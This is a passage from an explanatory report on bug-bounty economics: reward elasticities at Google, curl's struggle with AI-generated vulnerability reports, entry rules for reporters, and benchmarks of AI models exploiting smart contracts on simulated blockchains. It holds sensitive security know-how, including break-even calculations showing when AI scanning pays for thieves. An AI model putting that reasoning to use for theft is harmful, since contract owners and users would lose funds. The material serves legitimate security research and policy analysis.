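These differences are statistically significant but less worrying than they look, because attackers prefer to target the released version that ordinary people use. A researcher who reports a flaw in a test version may also have stopped it from reaching the released one.

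The technical causes overlapped more. Reading or writing outside a program's allotted memory was the most common kind of exploited flaw in both browsers. It was also the most common kind in outsiders' reports on Firefox and the second most common in those on Chromium. But XPConnect, the Firefox component with the most exploited flaws, rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. With only 18 exploited Firefox flaws, two or three more could have changed the ranking.

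The assumption that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws therefore seems reasonable for severe flaws in released browsers, but would be less so for a programme that pays for any valid flaw. Makers can correct some of the mismatch by paying more for the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit, as the study recommends. It also recommends encouraging researchers to look at test versions, where flaws can be fixed before most users are exposed.

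Outsiders also found different flaws from the makers' staff. On Chromium, 32.5% of internal reports described the kind of memory error that attackers exploited most often, while outsiders most often reported that the program was using memory it had already released. This is a good argument for running a bounty as well as an internal team.

### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most important websites and services, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important ones stayed the same. Wang and colleagues studied 957 flaws reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July, leaving out flaws from special events and grants.

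Elasticity, the usual measure of response to a price, is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the reward brings in about 20% more flaws. Wang and colleagues used the average amount Google actually paid as the price.

| Type of flaw | Reported per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity |
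|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

Google's monthly bounty payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, and it received reports of 13 more flaws a month. If the higher rewards caused all the additional reports, each one cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average payment. Most of the extra money went to people who would probably have reported their flaws anyway. The higher rewards may still be a good deal for Google if even a few of the extra flaws would have led to serious attacks.

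The number of Tier 0 flaws rose from roughly one every three months to more than three a month. The estimated elasticity was 7.24, but with so few flaws, the plausible range runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Researchers apparently could find flaws in Google's most important services but had not thought it worth their time. Flaws in ordinary Google applications fell by about half as a share of the total, which suggests that some researchers had moved to better-paid targets.

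Higher rewards did not bring in more new researchers each month. They seem to have attracted a small group of unusually productive ones, and researchers who had taken part before also found more Tier 0 flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws by chance while using Google's products and would report them for any reasonable payment, but that a smaller number search for flaws for a living and go where rewards are higher.

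It is unclear how much of the change the rewards caused. Reports rose by only 11% in two other Google programmes with unchanged price lists, which suggests that the new rewards mattered. But a test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found a clear one only for Tier 0 flaws, not for the total. The average payment in those two programmes also rose by 76%, so part of the apparent price rise elsewhere may reflect a different mix of flaws, and the elasticities are therefore less reliable than they look.

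### A weak response to money, and more duplicates

Google's low overall figure fits earlier evidence from HackerOne, a large bounty platform. Sridhar and Ng (2021) found a low median elasticity in more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes there. According to Oyama and colleagues' summary, they concluded that researchers were motivated mainly by things other than money. Public credit, practice and the challenge may matter more to many researchers, particularly those with another job.

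Attracting more people also produces more duplicate reports. Zrahia, Gandal, Markovich and Riordan found that valid duplicates rose disproportionately when the Covid-19 pandemic increased the number of people looking for flaws.

Suppose a product has 100 flaws and each researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one. On average, ten researchers send 100 valid reports, which cover 65 different flaws and include 35 duplicates. Twenty researchers send 200 reports, which cover 88 flaws and include 112 duplicates. Doubling the number of researchers increases the flaws found by about a third but more than triples the duplicates. Because duplicates earn nothing, the share of valid reports that earn money falls from 65% to 44%, and a maker may have to raise its rewards to keep the same researchers interested.

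### Whether higher bounties can win sellers from brokers

A low elasticity makes it expensive to compete with exploit brokers by raising all rewards. Suppose a maker pays $10,000 each for reports of 100 severe flaws a year. It raises the reward to $1 million, and two people who would have sold to a broker report to the maker instead. The maker's annual bill rises from $1 million to $102 million, or more than $50 million for each of the two extra reports. Offering $1 million only for working exploit chains, as in the narrower programme described earlier, would cost far less.

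There is little evidence on whether such a targeted offer would work. HackerOne's and Google's records cover people who reported flaws, and nobody knows how many others sold theirs to brokers. Wang and colleagues had no data on people moving between bounties and brokers. Google also has separate programmes for Chrome and Android, the kind of product for which brokers advertise their highest prices.

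The strong response for Tier 0 shows that some skilled people change their plans for money. But $101,010 would hardly tempt someone who expects $900,000 from a broker, like the seller in the earlier example. Such a seller may ignore every increase until the reward approaches what the broker would actually pay, and then switch. If so, even an accurate elasticity at today's rewards would poorly predict the response to rewards ten times as large.

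### What AI may have changed

All these measurements come mainly from people working without capable AI. The browser records end in 2022, and the HackerOne results date from 2021 and the pandemic. Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main study in December 2024, before AI tools became popular with bounty researchers.

Their additional figures up to September 2025 show more reports and more new researchers, but fewer Tier 0 flaws late in the period. Researchers may have already found the easier Tier 0 flaws in 2024. The effect of AI is hard to separate from that of the higher rewards, especially because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and Google began paying for flaws in its AI products.

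In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, AI that makes vulnerabilities easier to find for both researchers and attackers speeds up the search but barely changes the competition between them. If AI helps attackers more than researchers, the software maker has to offer a higher reward to get the same protection. Beyond a certain point, the reward needed is no longer worth paying.

AI could also make the response to rewards stronger and more abrupt. A company can run twice as many searches when a reward doubles, but a person can't work twice as many hours. Suppose a search costs $500 in computing and has a 1% chance of finding a severe flaw, so that finding one costs $50,000 on average. No company would search for a reward of $31,337, but many would for $101,010. Companies using the same model would start at about the same time and find many of the same flaws, and the software's maker would pay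 only the first to report each one.

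## Bug bounties after AI made reports cheap

Bug bounties date from a time when finding and describing a flaw took skilled people days, which kept the number of reports down. AI removed that limit, first for false reports and later for reports of real flaws. A false report takes a minute to write and can take a maintainer hours to refute. Many people call both kinds of report "slop", but a remedy for false reports may not help with real ones.

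Suppose a team has 12 hours a day for reports and each takes three hours, so it can handle four of the ten that arrive daily. If nine of the ten are false, a filter that removes eight of those leaves only two to check. If nine are real, even a perfect filter leaves nine to handle, and the backlog grows by five a day, or 150 in a 30-day month.

People who send guesses also have different motives from people who have found real flaws. If a project pays $1,000 for a valid report and one in 200 AI-written guesses is right, each guess is worth an average of $5 for a minute's work. Without the reward, a guess is worth almost nothing. Someone who has found a real flaw may still report it for the credit, to advertise an AI product, or because they use the software.

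### curl with and without rewards

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the total at roughly thirty billion installations in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The project paid for valid reports through the bounty platform HackerOne until early 2026.

By then, most reports to the bounty were junk. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one false report that attributed the vulnerability to a function that does not exist and included an invented debugging session for a crash that does not happen. Another report, from December 2025, was 736 lines long.

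curl stopped paying on 1 February 2026 and moved its reporting to the code-hosting site GitHub. Reports became less frequent, although some slop still arrived, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, because GitHub's system lacked features it needed. For example, GitHub emailed the full text of each secret report and offered no way to publish rejected ones.

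The table shows curl's inbox through these changes. The figures come from Stenberg's newsletters of 20 December 2025, 27 December 2025 and 24 October 2026, the mailing-list archive *2026 August*, the blog posts *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), and a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
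|---|---|---|
| Week to 20 December 2025, with a bounty | 12 on HackerOne | 0 |
| Week to 27 December 2025, with a bounty | 9 | 1 |
| April and May 2026, no bounty | About twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day | 15–16% in April |
| First week of August 2026, after a month's pause | 7 | 1 |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | 13 awaiting release |
| 5 November 2026, a single batch from Anthropic | 45 | 5 |

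*ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that slop reports had practically stopped by spring. Ending the bounty was probably only part of the reason. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and they can't all have just closed a bounty. Better AI models are a likelier common cause.

Curl clearly kept receiving reports of real flaws after it closed the bounty. In April, Stenberg expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by mid-November it had confirmed 81. Rewards may still be useful elsewhere, because finding a flaw in curl brings publicity that finding one in an obscure library doesn't. In 2025, Stenberg had acknowledged that even lowering the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers, as Oyama and colleagues note.

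Most reports still don't describe a vulnerability. About 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug, which is worth fixing but doesn't help an attacker. Others accurately describe behavior that curl's documentation already warns about. A maintainer can often dismiss a crude fake quickly, but a detailed and technically correct report takes hours or even days to assess. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, so curl's bottleneck is mainly triage.

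Duplicate reports add to the work. The same flaw can be reported several days in a row, and Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load-balancing software HAProxy, has seen this too, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

The curl team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Only one person tried to get around the ban, by writing to Stenberg privately. Maintainers returned to reviewing new features and took holidays. Stenberg wrote on his blog that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The feared surge of reports did not come when the team began accepting them again in August.

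Curl confirmed about eight flaws in a typical month of 2026, so the pause may have delayed about that many fixes by a few weeks. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. No company bought a support contract to keep its access during the pause, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected someone else to handle any emergency, as people often do with a public good, and a month is a short time for a large company to sign a contract.

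By October the project was again struggling to keep up. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and write fixes, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Each report still takes the same total work, so the change helps only if enough outsiders take part.

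curl can't simply ignore minor flaws, because a finder can appeal to the organisations that run the CVE catalogue. Stenberg's *Category Archives* includes one such case, a bug involving web addresses that begin with a dot. curl fixed it in December 2025 but considered it too far-fetched to deserve a CVE number. The finder appealed, and MITRE asked curl to explain its decision in February, May and June 2026 before finally agreeing with it. Nobody was offering money by then. A CVE number is valuable to a finder as a public credential, so a project can stop paying and still have people arguing over its verdicts.

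### What other programmes did

The Internet Bug Bounty, a program run through HackerOne and funded by software companies, had rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source projects since 2012. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% of it for discoveries and 20% for fixes. In spring 2026 it stopped taking submissions. HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between the number of findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

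That is a sensible reason to stop subsidising discovery, but the pause does not give maintainers more time. To do that, the sponsors would have to spend the money on triage and fixes instead.

Node.js, which lets developers run JavaScript on servers, was one of the first projects to lose its rewards. It had relied on the fund since 2016 and, as a volunteer project, has no budget of its own for a bounty. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* promises the same response times as before and says the project will reconsider rewards if it finds a sponsor. In February, before the pause, Node.js had stopped accepting reports from people with no track record on HackerOne.

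Google placed restrictions on AI-generated reports in its open-source reward programme in March, and by October it had reportedly frozen the programme. Yet it paid for XBOW's Chrome exploit chain that same year. Google owns Chrome, has staff to repair it, and can ask for a complete exploit chain, which few people can produce. A volunteer project has none of these advantages, so it makes sense that rewards would last longest where the software's maker can act on the reports.

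### Screening the people who report

Programmes that still take reports from the public have added rules to keep junk out. In March 2026, the bounty platform Bugcrowd, whose queue grew by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who send masses of low-effort reports. Others make every reporter meet some condition first. The examples below come from a review by Oyama and colleagues.

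| Condition | Example | Burden on an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Working proof | GitHub's own programme, since May 2026 | Time to build a demonstration |
| Refundable deposit | Cantina | Money tied up and at risk |
| Reputation threshold | Sherlock withholds payment until a researcher has enough valid reports | Newcomers work without pay at first |
| Cap on reports | Immunefi allows new users one report a day until their first paid one | Delay |
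| Identity check | Platforms that require users to identify themselves | Loss of privacy, and exclusion in some countries |

Requiring proof is the best of these at catching false reports, since an invented crash won't happen when somebody runs the demonstration. Writing a demonstration used to take an honest finder a lot of work, but Stenberg says AI now produces one with "a prompt or two", so the requirement no longer limits the number of real reports. A demonstration also can't show whether a real bug is a vulnerability, and making that judgement takes curl a lot of time.

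A strict demand for proof can exclude even serious flaws. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, the secret codes that give access to a system. Reviewers wanted evidence that the keys worked, which GitGuardian could have obtained only by breaking in, and they closed the reports without paying.

Caps can delay valid reports as well as false ones. A company with 45 findings and a limit of one report a day has to choose which to send first, so it does some of the ranking that the maintainer would otherwise do. But a limit on each person doesn't limit the total. A hundred people can each send a report on the same morning, and a spammer can open a hundred accounts unless the platform checks identities.

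Deposits work only if the platform can tell a spammer from an honest person who is wrong. Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam or low-effort AI output, and returns it if it rejects a report made in good faith. Suppose a similar platform asks for a $50 deposit and pays $500 for each valid report. The table shows what four kinds of reporter could expect to gain or lose per report. The costs are for their time or computing.

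| Reporter | Chance of the reward | Cost of a report | Expected gain without a deposit | Chance of losing the deposit | Expected gain with a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 1% | $1 | $4 | 99% | –$45.50 |
| Honest newcomer | 10% | $40 | $10 | 30% | –$5 |
| Experienced researcher | 40% | $100 | $100 | 2% | $99 |
| Company with a good AI scanner | 30% | $20 | $130 | 2% | $129 |

The deposit deters spammers, but it also deters honest newcomers, whose clumsy reports resemble spam. If the platform wrongly kept a newcomer's deposit only 10% of the time, the newcomer would still expect to gain $5 and would keep reporting. A user who stumbles on a flaw and wants no reward can only lose money from a deposit, so may not report it. Someone with ten reports waiting would also have $500 tied up, a serious obstacle for a student or a researcher in a poor country. The deposit hardly affects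 the company, so it would not have relieved curl of its load of mostly genuine reports.

### When a rule against spam helps attackers

Attackers don't submit reports, so they don't pay deposits or wait for permission. Oyama and colleagues study how this affects a software maker. They extend the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. In their version, researchers must give up money, time or privacy to enter, and the maker pays to process reports. The number of reports grows with the total effort researchers put into searching.

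Researchers keep joining as long as their expected gain covers the entry cost. Each newcomer makes the others less likely to win, so the group stops growing when

expected gain per researcher = entry cost

If a platform raises the entry cost, some researchers leave until the gain for those who remain has risen to match it. In this model the expected gain also works out to equal the cost of a researcher's own effort, *c_w* × *α*² / 2. Here *α* is the effort and *c_w* shows how expensive searching is. Each remaining researcher's effort is therefore

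*α* = √(2 × entry cost / *c_w*)

Fewer researchers thus search harder, because each has fewer rivals. The question is whether their extra effort makes up for the people who left.

In the paper's main example, which has ten attackers and a *c_w* of 2, a new rule raises the entry cost from 0.1285 to 0.1750 in the model's arbitrary units. The number of researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8 (the model allows fractions of a person). Each remaining researcher searches about 17% harder, but total effort falls by 60%, and attackers find about 41% more of the severe flaws first.

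The maker's costs change in three ways. *β* is its triage burden, the cost of handling the reports that one unit of search effort produces.

| Cost to the maker | Change after the new rule |
|---|---|
| Losses from attacks | About +3.6 |
| Bounties paid | About –2.4 |
| Triage | About –5.6 × *β* |

If triage costs nothing, the rule increases the maker's total cost by about 1.18 units, because the extra attacks cost more than the maker saves on bounties. The saving on triage grows with the burden *β* and offsets that loss when *β* reaches 1.18/5.58, or about 0.211. When *β* is 0.4, the rule lowers the maker's total cost from 16.8 to 15.7.

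The break-even point falls to 0.118 if each successful attack costs the maker 10 units instead of 30, and rises to 0.849 if it costs 100. At 100 units, the rule drives every researcher away, and the maker benefits only because triage had already made the bounty worse than no bounty. A maker with a lot to lose should therefore be wary of joining a platform with strict entry rules.

These results assume that the maker leaves its bounty unchanged. If it sets a new bounty after the rule change, the rule never saves it money at the paper's main settings. A maker that wants fewer researchers can lower its bounty, which also saves money, so it does not need a platform that discourages them.

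For example, at a triage burden of 0.2, the best bounty rises from 17.3 to 19.7 after the rule change, but the number of researchers still falls from 15.0 to 6.3. The maker's costs rise from 14.6 to 15.0. The harm shrinks as the triage burden grows and disappears at about 0.302. Above that level, the maker does best with a bounty so low that nobody takes part.

There is an exception when taking part requires so little effort that people do it even for a bounty of zero. The software maker then can't reduce their number by paying less, and can benefit from making entry harder. curl has been in roughly this position since March 2026. It pays nothing but reports keep coming, and limiting who may report is one of the few controls it has left.

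The platform may not notice the harm from a strict rule because the success rate per researcher can improve. In the main example, each remaining researcher's chance of being first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even though overall protection gets worse.

Oyama and colleagues suggest a cautious test that a maker can apply to its own records. Attackers can't take over more flaws than researchers have stopped reporting, so a rule has certainly helped if

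savings on triage and bounties > cost of one attack × drop in valid severe reports

Suppose a rule saves a software maker $60,000 a year, but the maker receives three fewer valid severe reports. If a successful attack costs less than $20,000, the rule has helped, because even three attacks would cost less than the rule saves. If an attack would cost $500,000, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never have found any of the three flaws.

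The model contains no junk reports, which are what the rules are meant to stop, and every report in it costs the same to process. It therefore understates the benefit of a rule that mainly deters spammers. A filter that removed only worthless reports would cut triage costs without driving anyone away, though GitGuardian's experience shows how hard it is to build one.

The numbers are also illustrative. Nobody has measured a real maker's triage burden in these units, so a company can't use 0.211 to decide whether to demand deposits. In the main example attackers win most of the races, whereas in reality they exploit only a small percentage of published flaws. When Oyama and colleagues adjusted the attackers' gain so that attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, which means entry rules would benefit more makers. The rules would do even less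 harm if researchers and attackers mostly look for different flaws. It is safer to conclude that a burden on honest researchers alone gives attackers some advantage, which makers have to weigh against the time saved.

### Whether outside reports still deserve special treatment

Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for Google's programming language Go, questions whether maintainers should give outside reports priority. Open-source maintainers are generally free to ignore suggestions, but by custom they answer vulnerability reports quickly, keep the finder informed and give credit. In return, the finder provides a rare insight and keeps the flaw secret so that maintainers can release a fix before attackers learn of it.

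Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that outside reports, and keeping them secret, are no longer worth much. Maintainers can find the flaws themselves by running an AI model, and attackers can do the same, so secrecy hides little from attackers. Deciding which findings are real is now the scarce work, and a stranger can't help much with it because the maintainer has to check the stranger's judgement too. Valsorda concludes that maintainers should spend their time on triage, quick repairs and prevention, and run AI checks as a routine part of development.

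This lets a maintainer scan on a free weekend, stop when the list gets too long, and ignore a finding without anyone appealing to MITRE. curl's public handling of minor flaws is a step in this direction. Valsorda had thought curl's July pause went too far but, while writing the essay, could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

The argument is weaker where different searches find different flaws. wolfSSL's own AI testing had missed the certificate flaw that Anthropic found. curl had fixed 200 to 300 bugs with the help of several AI scanners by May 2026, but in September an outside report, again from Anthropic, revealed curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Valsorda admits that not everyone has access to the best models and expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. Until they do, a maintainer can learn something new from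 a report by someone with a better model.

Running the model also costs far less than checking what it finds. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. That comes to 9 cents of computing and $36 of labour per finding. A volunteer working one evening a week would need more than a decade to check them all.

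Such a volunteer gains more from a good outside report than from another scan. Stenberg asks finders to begin with a few sentences in their own words, include a program that triggers the flaw, and propose a patch. Even a patch that is 80% right saves work. A finder who does all this has done part of the triage, which Valsorda thinks only trusted people can do. The maintainer still has to check the result, but can start by running the finder's program to see whether it triggers the flaw. Stenberg says reports to curl rarely contain fixes, which suggests that reports this complete are still uncommon.

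Valsorda is in an unusually good position. He works with a group of professional maintainers whom several companies keep on retainer, so they can plausibly run models and act on the results. Nobody was going to do that for FatFs, whose maintainer did not respond to the outside firm that found its flaws.

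## Smart contracts as a test case with visible payoffs

A flaw's value to an attacker is easier to determine in cryptocurrency than in curl or Chrome, where nobody can give an exact figure. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The program holds digital money and pays it out by fixed rules without an employee's approval, for example to run a currency exchange. Smart contracts secure more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026).

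Anyone can see how much money a smart contract holds, and often its code too. Researchers can copy the blockchain to their own computer, let an AI model try to steal from the copy, and measure how much it takes without touching anyone's money. They also know how much the model cost to run, and some projects promise people who find vulnerabilities a fixed share of the money at risk.

### When a search pays for itself

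Searching is worthwhile when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. Let *c* be the cost of scanning one contract, *ρ* the share of contracts with a flaw that the scan can exploit, and *V* the money an attacker could take. If thieves and honest searchers are equally likely to get there first, each has a chance of *ρ*/2 of being paid. A thief receives *V*, and an honest searcher receives a share *b* of it as a bounty. The scan therefore pays

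for a thief if *V* > 2*c*/*ρ*

for an honest searcher if *V* > 2*c*/(*bρ*)

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) calculates break-even points assuming that a scan costs $3, one contract in a thousand is vulnerable and the bounty is 10%. A thief breaks even at $6,000 and an honest searcher at $60,000. The table applies the same assumptions to contracts of different sizes.

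| Money in the contract | Thief's expected income per scan | Honest searcher's, with a 10% bounty | Bounty needed to cover a $3 scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5 | $0.50 | 60% |
| $30,000 | $15 | $1.50 | 20% |
| $60,000 | $30 | $3 | 10% |
| $600,000 | $300 | $30 | 1% |

Between $6,000 and $60,000, only thieves have a financial reason to look for flaws. Cheaper AI would shift this range without removing it. If a scan cost 30 cents, the two thresholds would fall to $600 and $6,000, and thieves would start on smaller contracts. A successful thief can also pay for more searching than a bounty hunter can. Stealing $100,000 pays for about 33,000 further scans, while a 10% bounty on the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

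The dollar thresholds depend heavily on how common flaws are. If one contract in 10,000 is vulnerable, they rise to $60,000 and $600,000. The tenfold gap between them comes only from the 10% bounty, and it doesn't apply to the contract's owner, who could lose the whole sum. If a thief has an even chance of finding the flaw first, scanning a $6,000 contract at the original flaw rate is worth $3 to the owner, the same as to the thief. This supports Gervais and Zhou's suggestion to give project owners the tool directly. Lowering scanning costs only for honest searchers would also narrow the gap.

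### What AI models could steal in tests

Gervais and Zhou built a system called A1, which gives a language model tools for reading a contract and testing attacks on a copy of the blockchain. The model gets up to five attempts and sees the result of each. It succeeds only if it ends with more money than it started with.

Six AI models each made two attempts to exploit each of 36 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between April 2021 and April 2025. The 432 runs cost $335 in total. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the contracts, and the best results add up to $9.33 million, although one contract accounts for $8.59 million of that. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average of $3.59 per run, while Google's Gemini Flash succeeded in 15% at about three cents per run.

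The researchers also estimated how often A1 would have found a working exploit before the real attack. With o3-pro, the chance was 46.5% if the scan started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% after a day's delay and 21% after a week. The paper's summary reports a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range measures only whether a run would have finished before the attack, while the second also accounts for runs that found no exploit.

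Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in a research project with Anthropic. The benchmark contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated money. Models may have read about the older attacks during training, so the researchers also looked separately at the 34 contracts attacked later. Three models exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million, and two contracts made up 92% of that sum. Every contract in the benchmark had a known flaw, so these results don't establish whether scanning unfamiliar contracts is profitable, which the researchers also tested.

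In an October 2025 test, two models scanned 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, each linked to at least $1,000 of tradable funds. Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 together. The scan with the cheaper model, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. A thief would have made $218 after paying for the scan. An honest searcher with a 10% bounty would have earned $369, for a net loss of more than $3,100. The models found flaws in about 0.07% of the contracts, close to the 0.1% rate that Gervais and Zhou used.

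The researchers wrote to the developers of one contract and got no reply. While they were arranging a rescue, an anonymous person found the same flaw, moved the money out and returned it to its owners. The researchers couldn't find a way to contact the other contract's developer, and four days after the AI discovered that flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. Other people found both flaws very quickly, though two cases are too few to establish a rate of rediscovery. Nobody was offering a bounty that the researchers could collect, so even a 10% bounty was an optimistic assumption for these contracts.

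### Results from 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on smart contract flaws from past security audits. The best model exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, objected that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" can't be exploited in practice.

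*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 22 attacks that happened after the models came out. The best model detected 65% of the flaws, but in 110 attempts no model completed a profitable exploit.

That result was soon outdated. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated SCONE-bench, for $35 million in simulated money. The real attacks on those contracts were all too recent for the model to have read about. The model had eight tries at each contract, but each try cost only a few dollars, so a thief could afford eight too.

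Models still find it harder to repair smart contracts than to attack them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on past attacks and checked each patch by replaying the attack along with earlier legitimate payments. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on exploitation, at $2.39 per contract. Its patches stopped the attack in 48% of cases, but only 23% also let the legitimate payments through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 99% of the attacks but nearly always broke the contract for honest users. The patching and exploitation tests used different sets of contracts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

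Many contracts can't be patched because their developers didn't build in a way to replace the code after launch. Of the 541 contracts in the benchmark, only 153 had the usual design for upgrades.

### Losses and bounty queues

If searching has become cheaper, there should be more attacks and more of them on small targets. The security firm PeckShield counted between 15 and 20 cryptocurrency hacks a month from January to March 2026, around 40 a month from April to June, and 50 in August, according to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*. August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that PeckShield counted 64 major hacks and $268.8 million in losses in November.

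These counts include thefts that did not involve flawed contracts. The theft from the exchange Binance made up almost all of October's $6.48 billion total. For November, another security firm, CertiK, attributed $207.6 million of $268.2 million in losses to breaches of crypto wallets (Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) likewise reports that the year's thefts increasingly relied on stolen keys and deceived employees. Scanning contracts, however cheap, would have prevented little of this theft.

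A narrower figure, for attacks on old contracts, fits the prediction better. LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that CertiK found 73 incidents in the first half of 2026 in which attackers exploited a code flaw in a contract at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025. That is about three times the 2025 monthly rate. A thief would turn to old contracts once scanning cost a few dollars, because nobody had thought them worth a week of a specialist's time. CertiK's Natalie Newson cautions that it is difficult to prove an attacker used AI.

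Bounty programmes for smart contracts have the same problem as curl. zkSecurity, which sells audits and an AI scanner, describes queues that mix valuable findings with duplicates and slop, and says that closing a programme is becoming normal. It would rather programmes sort reports faster and charge for junk. Cantina and Immunefi, whose deposits and report caps Oyama and colleagues describe, serve this market.

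False reports should be easier to deal with for smart contracts than at curl. A platform can run the finder's exploit on a copy of the blockchain, and if it makes a profit, most of the triage is done. Duplicates remain a problem because repeat reports of a real flaw also pass this test.

### Paying a share of the money at risk

A bounty set as a percentage rises automatically with the possible damage. Xiao and colleagues found that the takings from an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held and hardly at all on the complexity of its code. The contract's balance is therefore a better basis for pricing a bounty than the finder's effort.

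Raising the percentage helps most with medium-sized contracts. For a $30,000 contract, a 20% bounty is enough to make the scan worthwhile. For a $10,000 contract, the bounty would have to be 60%, and the owner would do better to spend $3 on a scan.

A percentage reward can also encourage finders to wait. The flaw that the anonymous rescuer dealt with was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June. A finder who expects a contract to grow has the same reason to delay a report as one in Ozment's auctions.

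### Deals with rescuers and thieves

When nobody can patch a smart contract, the only way to protect its money may be to move it out before a thief does. zkSecurity reports that in 2026 rescuers used a flaw to save roughly $1.5 million from one system, while someone drained another that had the same setup mistake. But observers can't distinguish a rescue from a theft until the money is returned.

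In a safe-harbour agreement, a project promises in advance not to sue anyone who moves at-risk money to a named address, and states what fee the rescuer may keep. This gives honest people a reason to act within minutes, when there is no time to ask permission. The promise binds only the project, so prosecutors and users whose money was moved may still decide to take legal action against the rescuer.

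Without such an agreement, projects often bargain after the theft. Hydration, a cryptocurrency lending service, offered 10% to the person who had taken about $2.23 million from it (White, in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*). Chainflip, which exchanges one currency for another, offered the thief 10% of the $12 million it lost and threatened to involve the police (White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*).

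Such an offer may be the victims' best hope once the money is gone, but it weakens the incentive to report flaws for a bounty. If a thief who returns the money gets the same 10% as a finder who reports the flaw, stealing first has an advantage, because the thief can take everything and then decide whether to give it back. The only remaining reasons to report are conscience and the risk of prison. A project could restore some of the incentive by committing in advance to pay reporters more than it would ever pay a thief, though it might find this promise hard to keep after losing $12 million.

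### Scans before launch, and insurance

A contract is easiest to fix before launch, when it holds no money and anyone on the team can change the code. Attackers also learn nothing from a scan at this stage. Peng and colleagues consider such a scan a useful check because all or nearly all of their models detected the flaws behind six of the 22 attacks. But the best model missed more than half of the flaws in EVMbench, so a clean result could give developers false confidence.

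A clean scan also becomes less reliable with time, because thieves can scan the same code with next year's model. The owner can rescan it too, and four scans a year at $3 each cost only $12. But if a later scan finds a flaw in a contract that can't be changed, the owner can only ask users to stop using it.

This happened on a large scale in December 2026 with Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned that some of the service's cryptography was no longer safe. It didn't explain the weakness, and told users to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks. Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time (White, in *Assume it's cooked*). Each user had to act individually, much as each wolfSSL user had to install an update.

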